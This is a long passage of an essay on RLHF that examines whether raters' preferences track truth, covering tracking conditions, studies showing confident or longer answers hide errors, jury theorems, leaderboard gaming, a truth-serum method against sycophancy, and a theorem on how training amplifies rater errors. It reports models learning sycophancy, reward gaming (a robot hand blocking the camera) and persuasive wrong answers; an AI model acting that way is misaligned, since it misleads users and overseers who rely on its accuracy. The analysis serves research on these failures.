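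The drops are small enough to be noise, and the RLHF stage was not meant to improve search. But the pattern would be expected if training on preferences mainly changes the qualities a judge can see in an answer. Arena-Hard, the test that improved, relied on a judge's preference, as did the training, so the gain doesn't show that the answers became more accurate.

Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model whose last training stage includes RLHF as one component, rather than having a separate RLHF stage at the end. This last stage also uses reward models, automatic checks and signals of whether a task succeeded. The model was also distilled from Muse Spark, a much larger Meta model. It learned to match Muse Spark's predictions during pretraining, later trained on examples of Muse Spark's work, and then trained on its own answers with token-by-token feedback from Muse Spark.

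Some of those examples came from Muse Spark's RLHF runs. Meta kept the ones that had scored above a threshold, then removed the scores and any grader comments. The smaller model could therefore learn to imitate an answer that a reward model had scored highly, with no record of why. If raters had systematically preferred a confident tone, Muse Glimmer could have learned that tone even if no rater had seen any of its answers.

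Mellum 2, a coding model from JetBrains, has no RLHF stage. In *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) describe fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on maths and executable code. This suits a programming assistant because much of its output either works or doesn't. These rewards don't directly measure whether the model explains a bug clearly or is polite to a beginner, so it has to learn such habits from the text and examples used earlier in training.

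These four recipes come from models with between 8 billion and 106 billion parameters, released openly, and the largest commercial systems may work differently.

### Where human judgement still comes in

For problems with a known answer or a set of tests, developers can check solutions against those and no longer need to ask a rater which one looks better. If the check is sound, a persuasive wrong answer gets no reward. People still choose which problems to train on and decide what counts as passing.

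Human preferences, or models of them, still most directly influence the parts of an answer that have no such check, such as tone, length, creative writing, and whether an explanation suits its reader. Many factual claims also have no such check. A program can compare an answer about the Great Wall with a stored one, but it has no stored answer for what a clause in a user's own lease means. An answer that misreads the clause could still score well if it looks clear and complete.

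Much of this influence is now indirect. With InstructGPT, raters' choices trained a reward model, which was then used to train the language model. Rufus-Air's fine-tuning data comes from 17 public datasets, several of which contain answers written by other companies' models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. If those models were trained with RLHF, their raters' preferences may have carried over into Rufus-Air. An AI judge may also pass on human preferences, if its own training included human comparisons. So Rufus-Air may still reflect human judgement, even though Amazon paid for "no new human annotation".

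Longer chains also make it harder to find out whose judgement a model reflects. Ouyang and colleagues published their raters' instructions, their rate of agreement and a survey of who they were. These details show that raters put helpfulness first and that usually only one person judged each comparison. Zyphra's account of its last phase gives no comparable details about the people behind its reward model.

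Developers of closed models publish little about how they train them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) lists human feedback and training on written principles among the training methods. It also mentions crowd workers who choose between answers and test the models for safety. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) describes reinforcement learning that teaches the models to reason, and lists human trainers among the sources of data. Neither description gives the number of comparisons, the instructions to raters, or the share of the reward that came from human preferences. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often raters had to choose between two factual answers, or what raters were supposed to do when the more helpful answer was less accurate.

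## What it means for a rater's judgement to track truth

Of the 100 raters who compared the two answers about the Great Wall, 40 picked the right one. One of them might have remembered an astronaut saying that nobody can see the wall from the moon. Another might have known nothing about it and liked the more cautious answer. The training data records the same choice for both, but only the first rater's judgement tracked the truth. If the wall were visible from the moon, astronauts would have reported seeing it and the first rater would have picked the other answer, while the rater who liked caution would have made the same choice.

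### Nozick's two conditions

The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Knowledge and Scepticism* (1988), a reprint of part of his 1981 book. He proposed that knowing something takes a true belief that meets two further conditions: the person wouldn't believe the claim if it were false, and would believe it if it were true. A belief that meets both conditions tracks the truth.

The condition about what the person would believe if the claim were true is meant to exclude luck, though it can look redundant because the person already believes the claim and it is true. Nozick borrows an example from Gilbert Harman in which newspapers report the killing of a dictator and then all falsely deny it. One reader misses the denials and still believes the truth, but he would have believed the denials if he had seen them. A rater can be lucky in the same way, by choosing a true answer when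 the model happened not to produce a persuasive case against it.

For a comparison, suppose that answer A is true and answer B contradicts it. A rater who prefers A tracks the truth if:

- the rater would prefer B if the facts were the other way round and both answers kept their wording
- the rater would still prefer A if A were still true but something irrelevant changed, such as how confident B sounded

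The rater's method matters as well. Barrington's *Where Tracking Loses Traction* discusses Nozick's example of a grandmother who sees her grandson running about and believes he is well. She clearly knows this. Yet if he were ill, he would be at home and the family would tell her he was fine, so she would believe he was well either way. Nozick therefore held the method fixed. If the boy were ill and she looked at him, she would see that he was ill. Similarly, a rater who looks up a date tracks the truth by that method, even if they would have guessed at the end of a long shift.

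Barrington objects that Nozick gives no principled way to decide what counts as the same method. The same problem arises for raters, since "looking it up" could mean reading the original document or glancing at the first search result, and perhaps only the document would reveal a misquotation.

Most epistemologists now reject the idea that a person knows a claim only if they would not believe it if it were false, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*. In one of Barrington's counterexamples, we surely know that Socrates wasn't thinking about the new PlayStation when he drank the hemlock, but if he somehow had been, we would still believe he wasn't. This is a serious problem for a theory of knowledge, but it matters less for RLHF, where the question is whether raters' choices carry information about which answers are true. The relevant mistakes there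 are the ones a model could plausibly make.

A popular rival condition is safety, which Ernest Sosa proposed in 1999. Roughly, a belief is safe if it is true in all the nearby situations where the person holds it. Safety would be too easy a standard for raters. If a model almost never gets a capital city wrong, a rater who approves every answer about capitals will almost always approve a true one. But the rater would approve the rare wrong answer too, so the approval couldn't help correct it in training.

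### Right answers for the wrong reason

A rater who doesn't track the truth can still choose the true answer most of the time. Suppose a rater sees 100 pairs of answers, each with one true and one false, and the true answer is better written in 80 of them. This is plausible for human writing, because people who write carefully are often careful with facts too. A rater who looks only at the writing would pick the true answer 80 times, as often as a rater who looks only at the facts but gets one pair in five wrong.

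Now suppose the model learns to write every answer well, so that the true answer is better written only half the time. The rater who judges by the writing drops to 50 correct choices, while the rater who judges by the facts stays at 80. If the false answer is more polished in 70 cases, perhaps because it leaves out awkward qualifications, the rater who judges by the writing drops to 30. RLHF can cause this change by itself, since it makes whatever raters approved of more common, and a model may learn a style more easily than facts.

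Researchers can't change whether the wall is visible, but they can tell these two raters apart by rewriting the answers so that the myth sounds cautious and the correction sounds confident, then checking whether each rater's choice follows the claim or the tone.

Researchers could also measure how strongly raters respond to the facts. Suppose raters prefer an answer to a competing one 85% of the time when a figure in it is right, and 70% of the time when researchers replace that figure with a wrong one and change nothing else. The error lowers the preference rate by 15 percentage points. If exactly one of the two answers were right each time, a rater who tracked truth perfectly would go from 100% to 0%. A rater who never noticed the error would show no change.

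### Three rewards and two gaps

The true reward is what we want from an answer, which for a factual question is mainly correctness. The human reward is what raters approve of, given their instructions and the time they have. The learned reward is the reward model's score, and it is the only one of the three that the reinforcement learning step uses in basic RLHF.

The judgement gap is the difference between the true reward and the human reward, and the modelling gap is the difference between the human reward and the learned reward. Of the two answers about the wall, the correction has the higher true reward, but the myth has the higher human reward, by 0.41, so the judgement gap alone reverses the order. If the reward model has also learned to overvalue detail, it might score the myth 0.9 higher than the correction, and the modelling gap would account for the extra 0.49.

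The robot hand's blocking of the camera resulted from the judgement gap, because raters actually approved of what they saw. The endless rally in Pong resulted from the modelling gap.

Developers often test a reward model by how well it predicts raters' choices that were not in its training data. This test measures only the modelling gap between the model's predictions and the raters' choices. InstructGPT's reward model could have predicted its raters' choices equally well whether they had checked the facts or judged by tone.

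### A proof, a quotation and a poem

Raters can check some things on the spot, such as whether a list has five items or whether 17 × 6 is 102. Other questions have a definite answer that a rater lacks the time or skill to find, such as how two drugs interact. On questions of taste or value, there may be no fact to track.

Suppose a rater who can't follow university mathematics compares two proofs of the same theorem, one sound and one with a false step. A true theorem couldn't have been false, so we have to adapt Nozick's first condition by varying the proofs instead. We repair the bad proof and put a false step into the good one, leaving the layout and tone of both unchanged. This rater would have no reason to switch, so even a correct choice would be luck. If the rater asked a mathematician and followed the verdict, the choice would track the truth through the mathematician's judgement.

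Next, suppose a user asks what Ilsa says to the pianist in *Casablanca*. One answer gives the line as "Play it again, Sam", and the other gives it as "Play it, Sam". The second is correct, but the first is much better known. A rater who goes by familiarity will pick the first, and would do so whatever the real line was. A rater who finds and watches the scene will pick the correct answer. The same person's judgement could therefore track the truth if they had ten minutes to check, but not if they had only 30 seconds.

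One rater may prefer an autumn poem that rhymes and another a plainer one, and neither has to be mistaken. If there is no fact about which poem is better, raters can't be faulted for failing to track it. Parts of the judgement may still be factual. If the user asked for a sonnet, a rater can count the lines. The human reward can also differ from the true reward without any factual error. For example, we may want a poem that people still like on a second reading, while raters only skim. Questions of value often depend on facts as well. Whether a city should ban cars from its centre depends partly on what such bans do to traffic.

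### Confident answers and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how tone affects the errors people find. The researchers had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. For some answers, a hidden instruction told the model to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and unsure. A baseline set had no such instruction. Raters recruited through the research-participant website Prolific marked the errors in each answer. Because the instructions might change how many errors the models made, the researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

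| Tone of the answers | Factual errors, according to the researchers | Factual errors, according to the raters |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| No instruction | 20.3% | 4.3% |
| Assertive | 24.6% | 2.2% |

As the tone became more confident, the researchers found errors in more of the answers, while the raters found errors in fewer. If the researchers were right, ranking the three sets by the raters' judgements would have put them in reverse order of accuracy.

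The raters had instructions to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, so they may have been able to find many of these errors. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical rater must have spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time they had to read both answers, look for seven types of error and give each answer an overall score. The results may therefore reflect a lack of time as much as a lack of skill.

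Tone wasn't the only thing that changed, because the cautious answers also tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims. The researchers who designed the experiment used their own judgement as the standard of truth, which they describe as a useful estimate but not strictly unbiased. They also checked only a subset of the answers, so the two percentages in each row don't come from exactly the same answers. Earlier in the study, the team combined four raters' marks by taking the most common verdict. If they did the same here, an error that only one rater spotted would not have been counted. That would lower the raters' figures for every tone, but it wouldn't obviously explain why those figures fell as the researchers' own rose.

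In the earlier part, one group of raters marked errors in 900 answers, and another gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they liked. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the text the user had supplied lowered it much less. Since the scorers hadn't marked the errors themselves, they may have missed the mistakes rather than forgiven them.

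To check that raters were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer that belonged to a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as containing more factual errors, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking's team suspects that raters formed a general impression first and that it influenced their judgement of the facts. If so, asking raters about accuracy separately wouldn't be enough to get an independent judgement of it.

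Raters agreed about factual errors well above chance, at 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so their judgements of accuracy had some basis. Agreement was higher for refusals, at 0.94, because refusals are easy to spot. But raters can also agree because they make the same errors.

### Longer answers, lists and bold type

*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) compared preferred and rejected answers in several preference datasets and found that people favoured longer answers, bold type, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. GPT-4 favoured all of these, as well as emojis and links. An AI judge that shares people's formatting preferences would be poorly suited to checking whether those preferences had misled them.

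Raters' bias towards longer answers can have a large effect on training. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and Xu (2023) studied RLHF in three settings and found that scores rose mostly because answers got longer. Training on a reward that measured only length reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised fine-tuning. They traced the problem mainly to reward models, which were easily influenced by the bias towards length in raters' choices. The raters' own bias may have been modest, and the reward models made it worse.

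A preference for longer answers isn't always a mistake, though. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often want detail, which takes space, and sometimes ask for a long answer. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) likewise calls it an oversimplification to attribute people's preferences to length alone. The raters in Hosking's study liked longer answers only up to the point where the answers became repetitive.

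An answer's length carries some information about what people want. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Bu and colleagues found in 2025 that two ways of weakening the link between length and reward also made reward models worse at predicting people's preferences. On prompts where people favoured the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. Length is much weaker evidence of truth, because each added sentence can help the reader or contain another mistake, and a rater in a hurry sees the extra detail before noticing the mistake.

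### Choices that raters don't recognise

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives a reason to distrust raters' own accounts of whether facts drove their choices. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of short chatbot answers and explained half of their choices on a second page, which normally showed the answer they had picked. For four pairs, the page secretly showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice.

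Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. Psychologists call this choice blindness, a term from earlier experiments in which people defended choosing a photograph they had turned down. One of Wu's participants had chosen an answer that connected Lucifer's title of "morning star" with the planet Venus. When shown the other answer instead, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

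The experiment shows that people can give a sensible reason for a choice they never made, so a rater's written appeal to accuracy is weak evidence that accuracy determined the rater's choice. It doesn't quite show that the data used in RLHF is unreliable, though Wu presents the result as a sign of this. The answers were swapped after participants chose, so the original choices could still be recorded, and ordinary data collection doesn't involve swapping answers. Some participants may also have noticed the swaps and kept quiet, since 40% showed some awareness of them, and nine described the trick afterwards without having objected to any swap.

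The participants' first choices, which nobody had tampered with, matched those already in the dataset only 56% of the time, while random choices would have matched about half the time. Many of these pairs may have had no clearly better option.

In a separate experiment, Wu randomly reversed some of the choices in the same dataset before training reward models on it. With 10% reversed, the smaller model's accuracy at predicting people's choices fell by less than one percentage point, even though its scores changed noticeably. With half reversed, the data held no information about which answers people preferred, but the resulting scores still tended to rise with length. A reward model can therefore come to favour long answers without learning this from people's preferences.

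### Where judging is easier than producing

Supporters of RLHF can reply that, as with the backflip, judging a result is often easier than producing it. Someone who gave up on a sudoku can check a finished grid in a minute. In these cases the rater can see the evidence and find any flaw by looking.

A rater's judgement is a weaker guide to truth when the evidence lies outside the response being rated. To check a summary of a 40-page contract, a rater has to read the contract, which is most of the work of writing the summary. Hosking and colleagues mention a 2023 study of programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Running the code might have exposed some errors that people could miss when reading an explanation of it.

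Even where recognising a good answer is easier than writing one, a rater also has to reject bad answers, and a convincing bad answer can take very little effort to produce. A model can invent a quotation in a second, but a rater might have to search everything the supposed author published to be sure that the author never wrote it.

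## Why agreement among raters does not show that they are right

A majority vote among several raters can correct one rater's mistakes. This works well if raters make different mistakes, because the others will usually outvote whoever is wrong. But if most raters would choose the same wrong answer, adding raters makes the majority more likely to choose it.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives his result in modern form. A group votes between two options, one of which is correct. Every voter has the same chance of being right, which is above 50%, and each is right or wrong independently of the others. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties)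 and approaches certainty.

Suppose five raters are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are, and there are ten ways to choose the three and five ways to choose the four:

$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 \approx 0.84$$

If five raters judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. With 25 such raters, it is right 98% of the time. But if each rater is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2%. Adding raters makes the majority less reliable when each rater is more likely to be wrong than right.

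Raters' independence matters as much as their accuracy. If five raters are each right 70% of the time but always make the same errors, their majority vote is no more accurate than one rater's judgement.

Raters who never meet may still not be independent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, votes can be correlated even when no voter influences another, because voters may have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts or worked in the same noisy room. Dietrich and List (2004) proved in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that as such a jury grows, its chance of reaching the right verdict approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. For raters who don't look anything up, most of the evidence is the pair of answers on the screen.

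Suppose that 80% of the questions given to a panel are straightforward, and each rater gets those right 80% of the time. The other 20% come with a misleading answer, and each rater gets those right only 30% of the time. On average, a rater is right 70% of the time.

| Number of raters | Majority right on straightforward questions | Majority right on misleading questions | Majority right overall |
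|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| 5 | 94% | 16% | 79% |
| 101 | over 99% | under 1% | 80% |

The larger panel is more accurate overall, but its accuracy can't exceed 80%, and it is almost always wrong on the misleading questions, where training most needs a correction.

The rate at which raters agree doesn't show how accurate they are. If two raters independently choose between a right answer and a wrong one, and each is right with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², because they can be right together or wrong together. InstructGPT's raters agreed about 73% of the time. Under these assumptions, that rate would fit raters who were right either 84% or 16% of the time.

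### More comparisons can make a mistake more certain

When 60 of 100 raters prefer an answer repeating the myth that the Great Wall is visible from space, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the preference among raters in general might be close to even. With 10,000 raters and the same split, the margin is only one point, so a reward model will learn the preference for the myth more reliably, even though the myth is still false.

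Taking a majority vote before training can amplify raters' errors. Suppose five independent raters compare each of many similar pairs of answers, and developers record only the winner. If each rater picks the wrong answer 60% of the time, the majority picks it 68% of the time. A reward model trained on the individual choices learns to score the wrong answer 0.41 higher than the right one, while a model trained on the majority verdicts learns to score it 0.77 higher. The gap in scores grows because the vote removes some of the disagreement that would have kept it small.

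Working conditions might also push many raters in the same direction. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that raters under sustained stress, for example from reading distressing material, may come to favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort over answers that soon move on to advice.

Suppose 20% of comparisons come from raters in a state that makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. The overall preference then shifts by 3 percentage points, however many comparisons developers collect. An even split becomes 53:47, which gives the comforting answer a lead of about 0.12 in log-odds.

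Raters who work in groups under the same conditions also provide less information than the same number of independent raters. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgements of people in the same group. Together they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. This correlation doesn't change the 3-point shift, but a developer who treated all 1,000 raters as independent would calculate a margin of error about four and a half times too small.

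All these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that stress has changed raters' preferences in RLHF, and most of the evidence they cite about strain comes from content moderation. They propose an audit that would give models 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some neutral, and measure features such as how early an answer offers validation and how often it turns to advice. They have planned a pilot on three versions of Tülu 3 8B from successive stages of training, but report no results. The pilot would test whether the measurements are reliable and can detect differences between the versions, but not whether raters' stress caused any differences.

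Developers hold back some comparisons to test the reward model. If these come from the same raters as the training data, they contain the same bias, so learning that bias makes the model look more accurate.

### The beauty contest and the bubble

Developers can make raters' errors more alike by selecting for agreement. OpenAI chose InstructGPT's raters partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. This helps screen out careless raters, since someone who clicks at random will agree with a colleague only about half the time. But a careful rater who often notices errors that the others miss might agree just as rarely, and be rejected too.

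Paying raters for agreement would give even honest, well-informed raters a reason to choose the wrong answer. In *The general theory of employment, interest and money*, Keynes compared professional investment to newspaper competitions in which readers picked the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. Chicago Booth's *Keynes's ‘Beauty Contest’* reproduces the passage, in which the prize goes to the competitor whose choice is closest to the average preference of all the competitors. A sensible competitor therefore picks the faces that others are likely to pick, knowing that the others are doing the same.

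Suppose raters comparing the two answers about the wall earn a bonus whenever they match another rater chosen at random. One rater knows that the wall isn't visible but expects 60% of the others to choose the myth. That rater expects a 60% chance of a bonus for choosing the myth and a 40% chance for choosing the correct answer. If all 40 informed raters choose the myth to improve their chances of a bonus, agreement rises to 100% and nothing in the data indicates that the myth is false.

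AI judges can have the same preferences as human raters. GPT-4, for example, also favours long answers and lists. A judge that agrees closely with people may therefore have learned their mistakes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that as AI judges make more of the comparisons, a bias could pass from one model to the next without further human involvement.

When raters approve of a kind of answer, a reward model learns to score it highly, an AI judge trained on similar data may also rate it highly, and visitors to a public leaderboard may vote for it. All four judgements may rest on the same first impression, so they may not be independent endorsements.

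An answer that scores well only because other judges like it is similar to a share in an asset bubble, where the price rests on what buyers expect other buyers to pay. Keynes contrasted investors who hope mainly for a rise in a share's price with those who buy it for its income.

The comparison with speculators is imperfect because they may know that a price is too high and hope to sell in time, whereas raters may sincerely believe that the wrong answer is right. Many answers also eventually face a test that doesn't depend on anyone's approval, as when a program crashes or a traveller given the wrong departure time misses the train. Other errors may never cause any trouble. Few users, for example, will ever be able to check for themselves whether the Great Wall is visible from space. Even a serious failure will improve the model only if developers hear about it and use it in training.

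### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard launched in 2023, ranks language models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the one they think is better. The site turns these votes into scores with a version of the Bradley-Terry formula. The votes are the same kind of data used to train models in RLHF.

The design's strengths are that visitors bring new questions every day and can't favour a famous company if they don't know which model is which. But *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) lists the risk that models overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

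Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data covering 2 million of these contests and 243 models. They found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the months before it released Llama 4. The researchers couldn't see these versions' scores, so they couldn't measure how much Meta gained.

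To show that the practice could help, they submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so chance could easily explain the difference. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average by luck. The gain should be larger if the versions really differ, but the paper reports inconsistent gains from its simulations: about 100 points from 10 versions in one place, and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

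Singh and colleagues also tested what a company could gain by training on data from Chatbot Arena. They fine-tuned models on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from the site. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Some of this may be a real improvement at answering the questions that visitors ask, but a higher rank on the site needn't reflect a better model in general.

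Eight of the paper's thirteen authors work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. They disclose this affiliation, and it is a reason to look closely at their recommendations, but it doesn't explain the result with two identical models.

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it publicised a high Arena score for the Maverick model. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version people could download later ranked far lower. The leaderboard's organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to suit human preferences. Tuning a model for conversation can therefore greatly improve its rank. The rankings don't show whether the tuned version made more factual errors, because a vote doesn't measure accuracy separately from conversational appeal.

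The organisers had already introduced a correction for style in 2024. It adds countable features of the answers, such as their length and their use of headings, lists and bold type, to the formula for the chance that model A wins:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + w\,(x_A - x_B)\big)$$

Here s is a model's strength, x is a feature such as the length of its answer, and w is the feature's effect on votes, which the organisers estimate from the votes. The corrected ranking uses only the strengths. If the longer of two otherwise equal answers wins 60% of the time, the formula attributes the lead of 0.41 to length and does not add it to the model's strength.

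Correcting for length makes it harder for a model to climb the ranking just by writing more. But a program can't easily count a confident tone or a plausible false detail, so these still raise a model's score if they win votes. The correction can also penalise a model unfairly when its answers are longer because they contain something the visitor needed.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Dražen Prelec proposed a way of scoring people's answers that doesn't reward them for simply joining the majority. His Bayesian truth serum asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. An answer earns points if it turns out to be more common than people predicted, and a prediction loses points for being inaccurate. No one needs to know the correct answer to calculate the score:

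$$\text{score} = \ln\frac{\text{actual share giving this answer}}{\text{average predicted share}} - \mathrm{KL}(\text{actual shares}\,\|\,\text{prediction})$$

Suppose 60 people say that the Great Wall is visible from the moon and 40 say that it isn't. The 60 have little reason to expect disagreement, so they predict that 85% of the group will say it is visible. The other 40 know the myth is popular but have also heard it corrected, so they predict 75%.

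| | Says it is visible | Says it isn't visible |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share giving this answer | 60% | 40% |
| Average predicted share | 81% | 18% |
| Points for the answer | −0.30 | +0.78 |
| Points for the prediction | −0.18 | −0.05 |
| Total | −0.48 | +0.72 |

The correct answer wins although most people reject it. The informed minority do better under this rule by giving their real opinion, whereas with a bonus for agreement they did better by choosing the myth. More generally, a person's own opinion is some evidence of what others think, so people tend to expect their opinion to be more common than others expect it to be. Since they think others underestimate it, they see it as the answer most likely to be surprisingly common.

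The score encourages sincerity, though, and sincere people can be wrong. If 20% of people believe a false rumour and everyone expects only 5% to believe it, an answer endorsing the rumour earns 1.39 points.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used this score to train models against sycophancy, here meaning that a model changes its answer to suit the user's opinion. They gave a model a true/false question together with a user's opinion, and had it generate 64 answers, each with a prediction of how people would respond. They then scored the 64 answers as if they came from 64 people. Their theorems about this reward rest on three assumptions:

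- Each of the 64 answers starts from a private opinion, drawn independently from the beliefs the model acquired in training. The 64 "respondents" share the same prior expectations about how opinions divide, consider every answer possible, and try to maximise their scores.
- A private opinion is informative about the others, so holding a different one would change what a respondent expects them to think.
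- Sycophancy works like a weighted coin toss that has nothing to do with the private opinion. The answer either repeats the user's view or reports the private opinion honestly.

Under these assumptions, the team proved that honest answers receive a higher average reward than sycophantic ones if the group is large enough. They didn't prove that a group of 64 is large enough, or that training on the reward must make the model less sycophantic. A group that always tells the truth gets the same reward as one that always reports the opposite of what it believes, so the researchers rely on the model being mostly honest to begin with.

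The main experiment used SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, and tested it on 100 questions. After training, the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. But each experiment was run only once, and three of the four other models changed little on this test. Rewarding only the predictions, without scoring the answers, reduced sycophancy nearly as much as the full score, which the theory doesn't explain. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers worked about as well with roughly one-eightieth of the computation, so the method is mainly of interest when correct answers are scarce.

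Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show whether a model's answers are correct, because the reward pushes the model towards what it already believes. If the model repeated the myth about the Great Wall in all 64 answers and predicted each time, with full confidence, that the other answers would repeat it too, every answer would score zero and training would leave the myth in place.

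## How training magnifies small errors in raters' judgements

When 60 in 100 raters prefer the wrong answer about the Great Wall, a model trained on their choices can end up giving that answer nearly every time. The argument that RLHF magnifies errors in this way runs as follows:

1. On some questions, raters' errors mostly favour the same kind of wrong answer.
2. The reward model learns to give that kind of answer a higher score.
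3. Wrong answers are therefore over-represented among the high-scoring answers that the starting model can give.
4. So training makes wrong answers more common.

The last step is mathematical, but each earlier step depends on the particular raters and reward model and can fail.

### What harder training does to a 60:40 split

If raters prefer the wrong answer to the right one 60% of the time, ideal RLHF multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 1.5 to the power of β, where β is the optimisation strength. That is a factor of 1.5 at β = 1 and 7.6 at β = 5.

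| Wrong answers before training | After training at β = 1 | At β = 5 | At β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 20% | 27% | 65% | 94% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |

The raters are the same in every column, and 40% of them rejected the wrong answer. Yet at β = 5, a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer ends up giving the wrong one 88% of the time.

The bottom row is close to a limiting case that Shapira and colleagues describe, in which training hardly changes a starting model that already gives one answer almost every time. This helps preserve knowledge from pretraining, although very hard training still raises the share of wrong answers from 1% to 37%. It also preserves mistakes. For example, if the starting model repeats the myth 99% of the time and 60% of raters prefer the correction, training at β = 1 raises the share of correct answers only from 1%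 to 1.5%.

The same arithmetic improves accuracy when most raters are right. If 60% of them prefer the correct answer, a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer will, after training at β = 5, give the correct one 88% of the time, which makes it more reliable than a typical rater. Hard training works rather like a majority vote, because it turns a small lead among raters into a large one in the model's answers.

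Now suppose that 60% of raters prefer the right answer on four-fifths of the questions, and 60% prefer the wrong answer on the rest. If a model starts at 50% accuracy on every question and trains at β = 5, its overall accuracy rises to 73%, but its accuracy on the questions that mislead most raters falls to 12%. If it starts at 90% on every question, its overall accuracy stays at about 90%, because a rise to 99% on most questions offsets a fall to 54% on the misleading ones. An average test score could therefore show no sign of that fall. RLHF can make a model more truthful overall, as it apparently did with InstructGPT, and still magnify particular errors.

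### The covariance theorem

Shapira and colleagues proved a general version of this result, for any number of possible answers. Let g(y) be 1 if answer y is wrong and 0 if it is right, so that the average of g is the share of wrong answers. Ideal RLHF multiplies each answer's starting probability by a weight, w(y) = exp(β × reward), and then divides by Z, which is the average weight under the starting model. Writing E₀ for an average over the starting model's answers, the share of wrong answers after training is

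$$E_{\text{new}}[g] = \frac{E_0[g\,w]}{E_0[w]}$$

Subtracting the share before training gives the change:

$$E_{\text{new}}[g] - E_0[g] = \frac{E_0[g\,w] - E_0[g]\,E_0[w]}{E_0[w]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_0(g,w)}{Z}$$

The numerator of the middle fraction is, by definition, a covariance. It is positive when wrong answers tend to have larger weights than right ones. Since Z is always positive, training makes wrong answers more common if and only if that covariance is positive.

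Because every answer here is either right or wrong, the change also equals

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_{\text{wrong}} - m_{\text{right}})}{Z}$$

where p is the share of wrong answers before training and each m is the average weight within a group. For the two answers about the wall at β = 1, the weights are 1.5 and 1, so the change is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.1. That is the rise from 50% to 60%. The factor p(1 − p) explains why a confident model barely moves, since it is 0.25 for an even start but less than 0.01 if the model begins with 1% wrong answers.

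In the paper, g stands for agreement with a user's false belief, but the proof doesn't require g to stand for wrongness. It would also hold if g stood for the use of bullet points or a confident tone. A similar theorem covers best-of-N selection.

### Where the argument can fail

Raters' errors have to lean in one direction to push training away from the truth. Suppose 90% of attentive raters would choose the right answer, but a fifth of all raters click at random. The right answer still wins 82% of comparisons, though its lead in log-odds shrinks from 2.20 to 1.52. Training still pushes towards the truth, but less strongly.

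Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested much heavier noise in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a large reward model in place of raters. Random noise reversed about a third of 300,000 comparisons, mostly between answers of similar quality. The gains from training still grew with the number of comparisons in much the same way.

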